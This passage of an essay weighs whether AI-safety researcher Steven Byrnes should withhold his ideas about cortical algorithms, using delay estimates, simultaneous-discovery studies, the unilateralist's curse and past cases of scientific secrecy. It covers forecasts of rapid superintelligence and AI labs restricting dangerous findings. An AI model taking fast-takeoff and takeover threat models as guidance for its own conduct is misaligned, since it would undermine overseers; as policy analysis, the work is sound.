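| **Expected delay** | **about 20 hours** | **nearly 6 months** | **about 213** |

These results are averages over very unequal outcomes. In the modest case, withholding the idea has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of causing a three-year delay, and otherwise causes none. Even in the alarming case, it causes no delay about 90 percent of the time.

Most of the gap comes from whether the idea is correct and whether a capable builder would use it, which together make the alarming result 30 times larger. People who say somebody else will find the idea anyway are arguing about how novel it is and how long that would take, which together account for a factor of less than three.

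If at most one of the perhaps 30 to 60 rival theories of the cortical layers is right, a theory picked at random has a 2 or 3 percent chance of being correct. A theory can be partly right, and a claim about one layer is easier to get right than a claim about all six, so 5 percent looks like a reasonable starting point. Justifying 30 percent would require a reason to think Byrnes is much better at this than other theorists.

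The transistor shows how a published idea can go unused. The physicist Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent for a similar device in 1926, though he almost certainly couldn't have built one with the materials of the time. Bell Labs found his patent only in 1948, when it went to patent its own transistor.

Whether an idea is correct also affects how soon someone else will find it. Other people are likely to arrive at a correct idea about the cortex, because every neuroscientist can study what it describes, but a wrong idea may never occur to anyone else. The ideas most worth withholding may therefore be the ones that others find soonest.

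An idea also becomes less likely to be new the longer its author withholds it. Byrnes mentioned his unpublished ideas in 2020. If someone else takes five years on average to find such an idea, the chance that nobody else has found a given one by now is about 30 percent. If the average is three years, the chance is about 14 percent. If nobody has in fact found it, that is a reason to think the average is longer than we assumed.

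### Simultaneous discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas searched histories of science and listed about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, including calculus, oxygen and the telephone. Robert Merton later collected about 260 cases. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are focusing on the problem. He also noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries.

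Merton proposed that all discoveries are in principle multiple, and that those made only once need a special explanation. His evidence included the work of the eighteenth-century scientist Henry Cavendish. *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts that many of Cavendish's discoveries were still unknown after his death, and that other people made them again.

A list of cases shows that rediscovery happens, but not how often or how soon. Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office a few hours before Elisha Gray. Ogburn and Thomas list both Kant and Laplace for the theory that the solar system formed from a cloud of gas, but Kant published in 1755 and Laplace in 1796. The difference between a few hours and 41 years matters a great deal to someone withholding an idea.

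It can also be unclear whether two people discovered the same thing. Ogburn and Thomas admitted that Laplace's account was more detailed than Kant's, and *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) raises a similar doubt about the discoverers of the conservation of energy.

To estimate how often discoveries are made independently, researchers have to start from a whole population of ideas. Matt Clancy reviews several attempts in *How common is independent discovery?*. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 63 percent said that somebody had beaten them to a result at least once, and 1.2 percent said it had already happened on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5 percent. Structural biologists provide better data, because they deposit their protein models in a shared database before they publish. More than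 one team was independently working on 2.9 percent of the proteins there. Disputes at the American patent office over who invented something first give a far lower figure, about 0.02 percent of applications.

Clancy then asks what would happen if a scientist dropped an idea. If somebody else has a 2 to 3 percent chance of publishing it each year, the chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is 54 to 67 percent, and the average wait is 33 to 50 years. With a 40-year wait, the expected delay in the alarming case would rise from six months to almost four years.

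But that rate is for typical ideas, and important problems attract more people. In the protein database, the most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. For an important idea, Clancy tries a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, which leaves only a 12 percent chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years. The average wait is about ten years, still longer than in either illustration.

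In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) looked only at important inventions, checking the histories of about 190 from a Wikipedia timeline covering 1800 to 1970. For 105, somebody else had at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked, or had made a serious attempt to build the invention. For 72, or 38 percent, two or more people succeeded or came close. The rate did not vary much by decade or by type of invention.

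This is a lot of rediscovery, though less than some writers claim. Lemley argues in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more teams invent almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time, but the figure is only 55 percent even under Potter's loosest definition. However, Potter's count and Clancy's rates both miss people who would have made a discovery if someone else hadn't made it first, because researchers usually move on when they see that a problem has been solved.

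Potter also had to judge which inventors worked independently, and he generally trusted the historians. That judgment can change the numbers a great deal. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) examined 80 papers and classified 64 as simultaneous discoveries. Separate teams had made the discovery in only 34 of these. The other 30 came from authors who had spread their own finding over several papers.

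Another problem is that the formula uses a single rate. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, selected 12,564 influential papers that had displaced an earlier paper on the same problem, and treated those that displaced the same predecessor as versions of one discovery. A few discoveries had far more discoverers than one would expect if all ideas were equally easy to find. Their test for a shared discovery is loose, since their examples include Rosalind Franklin's DNA paper and Watson and Crick's, although Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. But Li and colleagues found the same pattern in three other collections, including Merton's.

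This unevenness makes the expected wait longer than an average rate suggests. Suppose an idea is equally likely to be easy, with a wait of one year, or hard, with a wait of 20. The expected wait is 10.5 years, but averaging the two yearly rates first and putting the result into 1/(Nr) gives less than two years. Since nobody knows which kind of idea Byrnes has, most of the expected delay comes from the possibility that it is hard to find.

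The Cold War is a rough test of how long a large community can miss an idea. American and Soviet mathematicians worked in partial isolation for decades. Clancy quotes the mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When he could finally ask a Soviet colleague, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. Yet opening the border had no obvious effect on the overall quality of American mathematics, perhaps because each side had already found or heard about the most important ideas.

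Clancy concludes that the most fragile ideas are those whose importance is clear only afterwards, because few people pursue them. Potter doubts that this is much of a risk, since his list includes inventions of that kind and the rate was still high, but he calls this weak evidence. The cortical algorithm as a whole is obviously valuable, and Flourish is already looking for it. But a particular fact about layer 2 might look like one of many minor findings until somebody sees that everything else depends on it.

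All of these studies concern human researchers. If AI systems doubled the effective amount of searching every year, a five-year wait would shrink to about 1.8 years, and the delay in the alarming case from nearly six months to about two months.

### Is one writer's contribution "epsilon"?

Byrnes called his own contribution to reverse-engineering the cortex "epsilon", a tiny share of the total effort, because other people had worked on it full-time for decades. If 100 equally good researchers would take ten years on average to find something, and one of them leaves, the average wait grows by about five weeks. That is a fair estimate of the delay Byrnes causes by not investigating the cortex.

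But that estimate is wrong for an idea he already has. If he alone has found a piece that everybody else needs, his silence delays them for the whole ten years, not a hundredth of that. His small share of the effort should instead lower the estimated probability that he was the one to find the piece.

Byrnes's share may be larger than a headcount suggests. The reader who asked him in 2020 about withholding his research also remarked that neuroscience has abundant data but few theoretical frameworks, and Byrnes agreed. He asked the reader to imagine that aliens drop off a trained image-recognition network in a world without machine learning. He thought 90 percent of scientists would start cataloging its parts, finding one that detects corners and another that detects red circles, and would never run out of parts to study. The other 10 percent would try to work out how the aliens had trained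 it, a task they could finish. If neuroscience is like this, most neuroscientists aren't competing with him.

However, Byrnes said he felt as if he had no detailed model of how the brain might work and was groping toward one. The scarcity of frameworks makes a good one more valuable, but also shows how rarely capable people come up with one.

By 2025 Byrnes was much more alarmed. He guessed in *Foom & Doom 1* that only 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate an impressive new kind of AI from superintelligence. He contrasts this with the forecast *AI 2027*, in which language models need millions of person-years to cross the same gap. His estimate starts when the impressive AI exists. Byrnes thinks that getting to that stage takes most of the work, and that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying.

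His model for this is AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. He argues that it takes a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to get it far beyond any human. He also can't think of anything that could hold a brain-like system back for hundreds of person-years after it had become impressive.

If he is right, one insight could greatly affect when superintelligence arrives. A technology that needs millions of person-years of further work has many possible bottlenecks, and a missing idea about the cortex may not be the main one. When at most 30 person-years of work remain, little else can cause much delay, so the arrival date probably depends on when researchers find the idea that gets them to the impressive stage.

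Greenblatt's objections would lower that input again. In his comment on the essay, he points out that a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet such models took many years to develop. He expects early brain-like systems to need about 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain, and he thinks closing that gap will take a while. If he is right, there would be many more ideas to find, and withholding one would cause less delay.

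Part of Byrnes's own argument also suggests that his silence is less useful. He expects that once people understand in broad outline how the brain figures things out, they can quickly find whatever tricks they are missing in the roughly 100,000 existing neuroscience papers. He calls this a "neuroscience overhang". If so, the outline is scarcer than the details, and a withheld detail about layer 2 would not stay hidden for long after somebody worked out the outline. Yet Byrnes publishes his broad picture of the brain and withholds the details. He could answer that his published picture falls well short of that outline, and that some of the withheld details would complete it.

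The modest claim, that Byrnes is very unlikely to have found anything important, is compatible with the alarming one, that an important finding would change the world quickly. If both are true, the expected delay from withholding the idea is a small chance multiplied by a long delay, as in the modest case. Either claim alone is misleading, because the first makes silence seem pointless and the second makes every blog post about the cortex seem dangerous.

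But "epsilon" is harder to accept now that AI safety is Byrnes's job. He also wrote in 2025 that the researchers who slow or speed progress toward AGI are those who experiment with toy models and publish the results freely. If people working at that scale set the pace, Byrnes, who has studied the brain closely, could contribute more than a negligible amount.

### The least cautious holder decides

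The formula assumes that the idea becomes public once another person finds it, but that person might also stay silent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* why such silence is unlikely to help for long if many people have the idea.

Their argument applies whenever each member of a group can do something alone that affects everyone. In 1859 many people could have released rabbits in Australia, and it took only one landowner who thought a few could do little harm. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

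Suppose several people have the same dangerous idea, and all of them want what is best for the world. Publishing it would do harm, but each person can only estimate the effect, and the idea gets out if even one of them wrongly concludes that publishing would do good. This can happen even if nobody is selfish and their estimates are unbiased on average. The outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which is likely to be higher when more people have the idea. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

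If N people each independently publish with probability p, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − p) to the power N. With p at 0.1, that chance is 35 percent for 10 people and 0.5 percent for 50.

The people looking for the cortical algorithm are not equally cautious, which makes silence even less likely. If ten people would each publish with probability 0.1, the chance that all of them stay silent is 35 percent. Replacing one of them with an academic who would publish with probability 0.9 lowers that chance to about 4 percent. A real group would probably include several such academics, and perhaps somebody as unworried as Hawkins. A company might also keep the idea secret and build the machine anyway, which would defeat the purpose of staying silent.

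The assumption that writers decide independently is also doubtful. Safety-minded writers read the same essays and discuss them with one another, so they may all stay silent or all change their minds together. This could make silence last longer within their circle, but it doesn't affect neuroscientists who have never heard of the argument.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less willing to act alone. One method is to talk it over until the group agrees, but discussing a dangerous idea may spread the danger. People who have the idea may also not know who else has it.

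Another method requires no communication. Before publishing, each person asks how good publishing would be if everyone else who had the idea had judged it harmful. In one version of their model, a person acting alone should publish whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. With two people, the estimate must exceed 0.54 times the typical error, and with four it must exceed the typical error itself. They also suggest imagining a vote among everyone who could publish and abiding by the likely result.

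Bostrom and colleagues note, as an objection to their own proposal, that mavericks who defied their peers have often done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote on whether to release them among the officials with access. They reply that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that scientists now win prizes for originality and so need less encouragement to act alone.

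The argument supports Byrnes staying silent even if he comes to think that publishing would be slightly beneficial. It also implies that his silence will fail once enough other people have the idea. How long that takes depends on how many of them share his caution. If one in ten of the people who might find the idea would neither publish it nor build anything with it, a five-year wait would grow to about five and a half years. If half would hold back, it would grow to ten.

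## Earlier cases of scientists holding results back

In 1939 a few physicists tried to persuade laboratories in four countries to keep quiet about nuclear fission and nearly succeeded. Scientists have since held back results on bird flu, AI and encryption. Their situations were not quite the same as Byrnes's, but their experience suggests when voluntary silence lasts and what it can achieve.

### Nuclear fission

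Leo Szilard most resembled Byrnes in 1934, several years before fission was discovered. As Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Szilard had realized that if a neutron could make some nucleus emit two more neutrons, a chain reaction might release enormous energy. He didn't know which element would do this. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and urged colleagues to share such results only with nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries. His colleagues thought the chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was considering at the time. They also suspected that he wanted money from the patent.

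Szilard was still working through the elements and hadn't reached uranium when Otto Hahn, Fritz Strassmann, Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch discovered at the end of 1938 that neutrons could split it. Other physicists quickly saw that a chain reaction might follow. Szilard's four years of discretion seem to have delayed very little, because the missing knowledge was which element to use, and he didn't have it.

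The next question was whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases enough neutrons to split others. Only Szilard and Enrico Fermi's group at Columbia University and Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris were doing the necessary experiment. In February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot that a bomb might be possible and that he might send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

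At the end of March 1939, before the Paris physicists had published how many neutrons each fission released, Szilard's circle cabled them a proposal. Physicists would still send papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists promised support, the editor of the *Physical Review* was part of the plan, and Fermi, who had first answered "Nuts!", had agreed to go along with the majority.

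Joliot refused because he and his colleagues believed in open science and thought a bomb was many years away. They doubted that everyone would keep a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the fringes of Columbia. If others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also seen an American news report that seemed to show the secret was already out, but the report had confused a harmless side effect of fission with the important result.

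*Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission on April 22, 1939 (the true figure is about 2.5). In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. This is good evidence that a single paper can prompt dangerous work, though fission was already public and the same people might have written their letters a few months later without it.

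American physicists agreed on secrecy in the summer of 1940. By then Szilard had withheld a paper on reactors, persuaded a graduate student to hold back his thesis, and proposed paying young physicists who gave up publications. A government committee had declined to act and suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Then Louis Turner of Princeton asked Szilard about a paper Turner had written, not realizing that it described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium. Turner agreed to hold it back, but in June the *Physical Review* printed a discovery by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who hadn't seen that their work was connected with fission and was the first step on the same route.

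Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee was deciding which papers could be published. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and a note crediting the authors' public spirit.

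Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because the German army was overrunning France, which made the danger much easier to believe. He also had an official position, and he needed the cooperation of a few editors rather than every laboratory. One of those editors handled nearly all important American physics papers.

### Did the secret slow the German program?

A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite might work. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the figure secret, but he agreed after a senior colleague, George Pegram, made the same request. The following January, Walther Bothe in Heidelberg measured much higher absorption. Germany then relied on heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing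 Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Piles of piles* (2020) also treats Bothe's result as an error, giving the distance neutrons travel in graphite, by one standard measure, as about 50 centimeters rather than the roughly 35 he found.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this story in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data and found that both sides had used the same wrong value for how carbon scatters neutrons. The table gives their corrected absorption figures in millibarns, which measure how readily a nucleus captures a neutron.

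| Material | Absorption (millibarns) |
|---|---|
| Pure carbon | 3.2 |
| Best American graphite, 1942 | 4.1 |
| Bothe's graphite | 7.7 |

Bothe's graphite was bad because it contained about seven atoms of boron per million, and boron strongly absorbs neutrons. His original result was about a fifth too high, but his practical conclusion about German graphite was sound. The secret American figure, 3.0, was close to the truth for pure carbon, almost certainly by luck, since the graphite Fermi used wasn't pure either.

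The Americans succeeded with graphite because physicists found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and had the wartime authority to take over a manufacturer's production. Germany's supply of American coke had stopped in January 1940, and its steel industry badly needed what remained. When the German army reviewed the program in February 1942, it knew about the boron impurities but judged that making purer carbon was practically impossible.

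Park and colleagues make a strong case that the secret wasn't decisive. Bothe might still have learned from a published American figure that the problem was his sample and not carbon itself. But Wilhelm Hanle, another German physicist, reported the boron only three months after Bothe's experiment, so the Germans would have gained little time. Bothe apparently never heard about Hanle's results directly, because the army distributed reports only to those it thought needed them. Nobody can say how much American secrecy about carbon delayed the Germans, if at all. The withheld plutonium paper could have mattered more, but its effect is equally unknown.

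### Bird flu

By the end of 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. That year two teams made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from one ferret to the next until it could spread by air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin combined a mutated H5N1 surface protein with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

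In December 2011 a board that advises the American government on biosecurity asked both journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board couldn't order them to. It wanted health officials and qualified researchers to get the full papers privately, but nobody had a workable system for choosing them and keeping the details from spreading further. Fouchier had also described his results at a conference in Malta that September.

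A World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favored full publication after a delay, partly because the details could help people watch for dangerous mutations in wild viruses. In March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and reversed its position, supporting publication of Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. *Nature* published in May and *Science* in June, so the board's request delayed the details by about half a year at most.

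In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, promised to pause the research itself for 60 days. They extended the pause and ended it after a year, by which time some governments had settled the conditions for such research and others were close to doing so. The signatories led many of the laboratories able to do the experiments. The American government had helped to pay for both projects, so its concerns carried weight.

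Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments, though nobody knew whether their viruses would spread among people. Reviewers could read the manuscripts, argue about particular details and vote. Reviewers have no such manuscript for Byrnes's conjectures about the cortex, and he can post them without a grant or a high-security laboratory.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, withheld ideas about the same general subject as Byrnes. In November 2018 its director, Nate Soares, announced that it would keep most of its new results private unless someone specifically decided to release them. One reason was that a clearer understanding of how minds work might help people build powerful AI as well as make it safe. Soares also thought his researchers shied away from ideas when they had to worry about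 whether each one would be safe to share. If privacy was the default, they could think first and decide about publishing later.

Two years later the institute reported that the research it had started in 2017, much of it private, had largely failed. Neither Soares nor the institute's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in the research to keep it as the main effort, and the institute later turned mostly to policy and public communication. The private work appears to have stayed secret, but outsiders cannot tell whether the secrecy delayed anything, because research that fails to make AI safe can still contain something useful to a developer.

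Critics objected that donors and other researchers could no longer judge the institute's work. Jessica Taylor, who did research there until 2017, wrote in a 2021 essay that managers had told researchers not even to ask one another what they were working on, since somebody with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. She also wrote that Soares had told her the pieces needed for AGI were probably already public, but that he wouldn't explain how they fitted together because doing so would be dangerous. She therefore couldn't check the belief that made secrecy seem necessary, and readers of Byrnes's forecasts about language models are in much the same position.

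The institute at least had several people who could have found the mistake in a secret idea, whereas Byrnes mostly keeps his ideas to himself.

### Weaknesses in encryption

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also added safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

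An Axios article, reposted in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (interstice, 2026), reports that at least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, told the National Security Agency (NSA) about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics. The government asked them to pause this work, partly because officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all of them paused. The discussions reportedly began in the summer and apparently stayed secret for months.

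Anthropic had published two other attacks in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One was on a proposed digital signature scheme and the other on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and neither affected any system in use. Publishing the methods behind the December weaknesses could have helped an attacker before anyone had time to respond, because those weaknesses affected cryptography in use.

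People can respond by moving to newer encryption standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers and use different mathematics that doesn't share these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027. The secret should become much less dangerous once everyone else has moved too, but that will probably take longer. Messages that attackers have already copied will stay encrypted the old way.

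The companies' discoveries show that independent rediscovery can happen very fast, though exactly how fast is unknown because the dates are secret. The two searches were not fully independent, however, because both companies were deliberately testing powerful new models for this ability. As those models improve, several companies may be able to find the same thing at about the same time. If the next generation of models could work out how the cortex learns, several others might likewise arrive at Byrnes's idea within months.

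*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports care in disclosing such weaknesses but not slower research. Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer and cofounder of a company that sells encryption products, writes that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of AI companies. The joint statement similarly says that American companies aren't the only ones doing AI research. For encryption, this is a reason to repair systems quickly while the weaknesses are still secret, but Byrnes doesn't have that option.

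### How silence gives itself away

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, then a Red Army lieutenant, got hold of some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short anniversary notice, he saw that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared. He concluded that Western scientists were building a bomb and wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union do the same.

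Breit's committee had removed a whole subject from the journals, and Flyorov was well placed to notice the gap. He had helped discover that uranium sometimes splits by itself, and American physicists had not responded. The bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes Igor Golovin, an associate of the Soviet program's leader, who said that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. These recollections are secondhand, and Soviet intelligence had its own evidence of the Western project, so it is hard to know how much the missing papers mattered.

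Something similar happened in November 2026, with different results from those in the joint statement. Anthropic had privately shown several cryptographers some findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new encryption standards. Knodel (2026) recounts in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that a group of respected cryptographers then put up a website promising a statement. They had formed the group to give calm advice about such discoveries, but people took its existence as a sign of catastrophe.

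Charles Hoskinson, one of the people who had seen the findings, gave another clue when he posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a string of characters that is practically impossible to turn back into the original text, but it is easy to check whether a guess matches it. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, somebody then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched.

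Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that rumors had spread for two weeks, including false claims that someone had broken the widely used RSA system. The published attack needs a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the universe. Aaronson couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the paper once the rumors started. Knodel thought people should have waited for the cryptographers' assessment.

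The government first warned the public about the separate, still secret weaknesses two days after the lattice papers came out. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how mixed messages that week left even security experts unsure how serious the threat was. Cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares soared. The companies and the government issued their coordinated statements partly to calm people down.

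Byrnes's silence reveals much less. Neuroscientists continue to publish on layer 2 of the cortex, so a single blogger who doesn't post about it leaves no gap in the journals. He does say that he has unpublished ideas and roughly what they concern, which could encourage an admirer to look there. An AI model could also read all his writing and guess at these ideas. But it would have nothing like Hoskinson's hash to confirm a correct guess, so somebody would still have to test each one as a theory of the brain. If Flourish or several leading theorists of the cortex suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a much stronger signal.

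### When restraint has worked

Voluntary restraint has been most successful when few people held the idea, they agreed to stay silent, they knew that the idea worked, and they could say when silence would no longer be necessary. None of the earlier efforts fully met all four conditions.

| Case | Few holders? | Agreement? | Known to work? | End in sight? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard's conjecture, 1934–38 | Yes, mainly one | No | No | No |
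| Neutron counts, spring 1939 | Yes, two groups | No | Partly | No |
| American fission papers, from mid-1940 | No, but few editors | Yes | Partly | Loosely, the end of the war |
| Bird flu details | Two teams, but others had heard | No | In ferrets | No |
| Bird flu research pause | Few leading laboratories | Yes | In ferrets | Yes, though extended |
| Berkeley institute's research | Yes | Yes | Unknown | No |
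| Encryption weaknesses | Yes, a few companies | Yes | Yes | Partly, from 2027 |
| Byrnes's ideas about the cortex | Perhaps one | Not with other searchers | No | No |

These cases are few and may be unrepresentative. A secret that nobody ever discovered wouldn't be on the list, so silence may work more often than the record suggests. "Worked" here means only that people stayed silent. It is uncertain whether their silence delayed anything dangerous, even for fission, though historians have had more than 80 years to study it and have the German reports.

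Byrnes may meet the first condition, since he might be the only person with his ideas. He can't know this, because anyone else who has them could also be staying silent. Once a second person had the same ideas, the unilateralist's curse would apply. Byrnes also has no equivalent of Breit's editors, because a neuroscientist today can post a theory online without asking anybody.

Byrnes's case clearly doesn't meet the other two conditions. Nobody has shown that his ideas work, and he can't name the year when safety research will be far enough along. Other people are unlikely to keep quiet too until they believe the danger is real. British physicists dismissed Szilard in 1935, when his idea was a conjecture, and their American colleagues accepted secrecy only after experiments and a war had made the threat plausible. Byrnes could make his warning more convincing by building a program that learns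 as the cortex does, but he doesn't want anyone to build one.

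## What withholding costs safety research

Byrnes's silence may delay brain-like AGI very little. That matters because his silence also does harm, mostly to safety research, including his own.

### Mistakes that nobody catches

At the end of 2025, Byrnes thanked the people who had improved his work that year. Herd had found a critical mistake in an early draft of two posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them completely. Another reader, Sharmake Farah, kept asking skeptical questions in comment threads, which led Byrnes to write two more posts.

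Criticism can also lead an author to fill a gap in an argument he still believes. While answering Greenblatt's objections to *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes noticed that he didn't know what had made language models more efficient since 2019. He asked for a list, looked into the question himself and published what he found. He stood by his forecast, but readers can now see why he thinks the history of language models doesn't count against it.

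Byrnes's early writing about the brain shows how much there can be to correct. His 2020 overview, *My computational framework for the brain*, prompted a reader to ask him about withholding research. He later added a list of things he would change. He had put the amygdala on the wrong side of his division between the learning and inborn parts of the brain, and given one theory of planning too much weight. He also told readers to assume that he had described "reward" wrongly in at least some respect wherever the word appeared. He remembered the comments on the post as very helpful, though he didn't say which corrections came from them.

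Publication doesn't guarantee this kind of help. Byrnes's *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* (2020), about a well-known critic of the idea that the cortex runs one algorithm, drew no comments. Byrnes later added a warning at the top that it contains "a number of mistakes and confusions", which he presumably found by studying more neuroscience.

Byrnes bases some of his forecasts partly on his private opinions about the cortex, so a mistake in an idea he withholds could mislead him and everyone who trusts him. His best reply is that correction would help the wrong people too, because a commenter who repaired a half-right theory of the cortex would be doing work that AI builders would otherwise have to do themselves.

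### A forecast with some of its reasons missing

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses that a human-level AGI could learn from scratch on one gaming graphics card. He says this guess comes mostly from his many opinions about which computations the brain performs. One critic complained that the essay mixed fairly uncontroversial points with claims "justified only by Steven's intuition", such as the claim that a small group that few people are watching will suddenly overtake everyone else. The critic wanted Byrnes to either support such claims better or leave them out.

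Byrnes infers from the forecast that tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once they know how. If so, government monitoring of the giant data centers would add only a little safety. One reader concluded that if Byrnes is right, AI governance is more or less hopeless. A government would need very good reasons to plan on that basis.

Byrnes has published more of his reasons than the critic suggests. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75 percent chance that a top gaming PC of January 2023 could run an AGI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. The estimate assumes that people have already spent a few years making the algorithm efficient. He starts from Joe Carlsmith's report on how much computing power it takes to match the human brain, and generally chooses figures near the low end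 of its ranges.

| Step | Byrnes's figure | Support he has published |
|---|---|---|
| Signals crossing the brain's connections each second | 10 to 100 trillion | Carlsmith's report, with reasons for lowering its upper limit |
| Arithmetic operations needed per signal | 1 | A paper on what the branches of a cortical neuron might compute |
| Saving if programmers write the algorithm directly for a chip | About 100-fold | Comparisons with other machines |
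| Learned information in the brain | At most about 100 billion bits | An argument that the brain stores far fewer bits than it has connections |
| Cost of training relative to running | About 10 million times lower than language models suggest | A comparison with human brains, but no explanation |

The first two steps give at most 100 trillion operations per second. The graphics card he had in mind performs about 83 trillion, which is nearly enough without the hundredfold saving and about 80 times what is needed with it. By contrast, the median answer of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was 300,000 trillion operations per second, even though their question set a lower bar for what counts as human-level.

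Byrnes said he was writing the post partly to find out whether discussion would change his mind, and he got technical objections. One commenter pointed out that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, whereas only a small share of the brain's connections are active at any moment. A chip that uses most of its operations on inactive connections would fall far short of 83 trillion useful ones. The hundredfold saving could make up for that loss, so the forecast may depend on the saving after all, and Byrnes said he was giving the hundredfold figure "without justification".

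In December 2025 he added an illustration. The Super Nintendo, a game console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer found that imitating it perfectly on a PC took a machine about 1,000 times as fast, or about 3 gigahertz. Looser imitations had worked on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, although they needed patches for particular games. They ran on machines about 120 times slower than the perfect version needed, a saving close to Byrnes's figure for the brain. But the size of the saving depends on the machine and the program, so estimating it for the brain requires knowing what the cortical algorithm is.

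The memory estimate raises the same difficulty. A computer engineer who works on AI chips assumed one byte for each connection in the brain, which came to 68 terabytes, and calculated that this would take about 960 data-center processors costing a total of $24 million. Byrnes's estimate of 100 billion bits is 12.5 gigabytes, more than 5,000 times smaller. Judging which estimate is closer would require knowing how much each connection stores, and therefore something about how the cortex learns.

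Byrnes has said outright at least once that he was withholding his side of such a dispute. Jacob Cannell, who has written about the efficiency of the brain, thinks that the cortex and neighboring structures do nothing fundamentally different from the familiar operations of artificial neural networks. Byrnes replied that he thought Cannell was wrong but didn't want to discuss it "for infohazard reasons". Cannell agreed that there was more to learn from the brain and said that any further discussion of it should take place offline. At least in that exchange, Cannell was another named writer who withheld, along with Byrnes and Herd.

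But some of the missing support probably doesn't exist. Byrnes wrote in 2023 that he had no great explanation for why brains seem to take so few resources to train, and the forecast in *Foom & Doom 1* is about training. The reader who asked him in 2020 about withholding also complained that he tended to list possible answers without explaining why he preferred them. The reader said the same of Hawkins and of their own thinking on the subject. Anyone who speculates about the whole brain has to take a lot for granted, and even an author who published everything would leave gaps.

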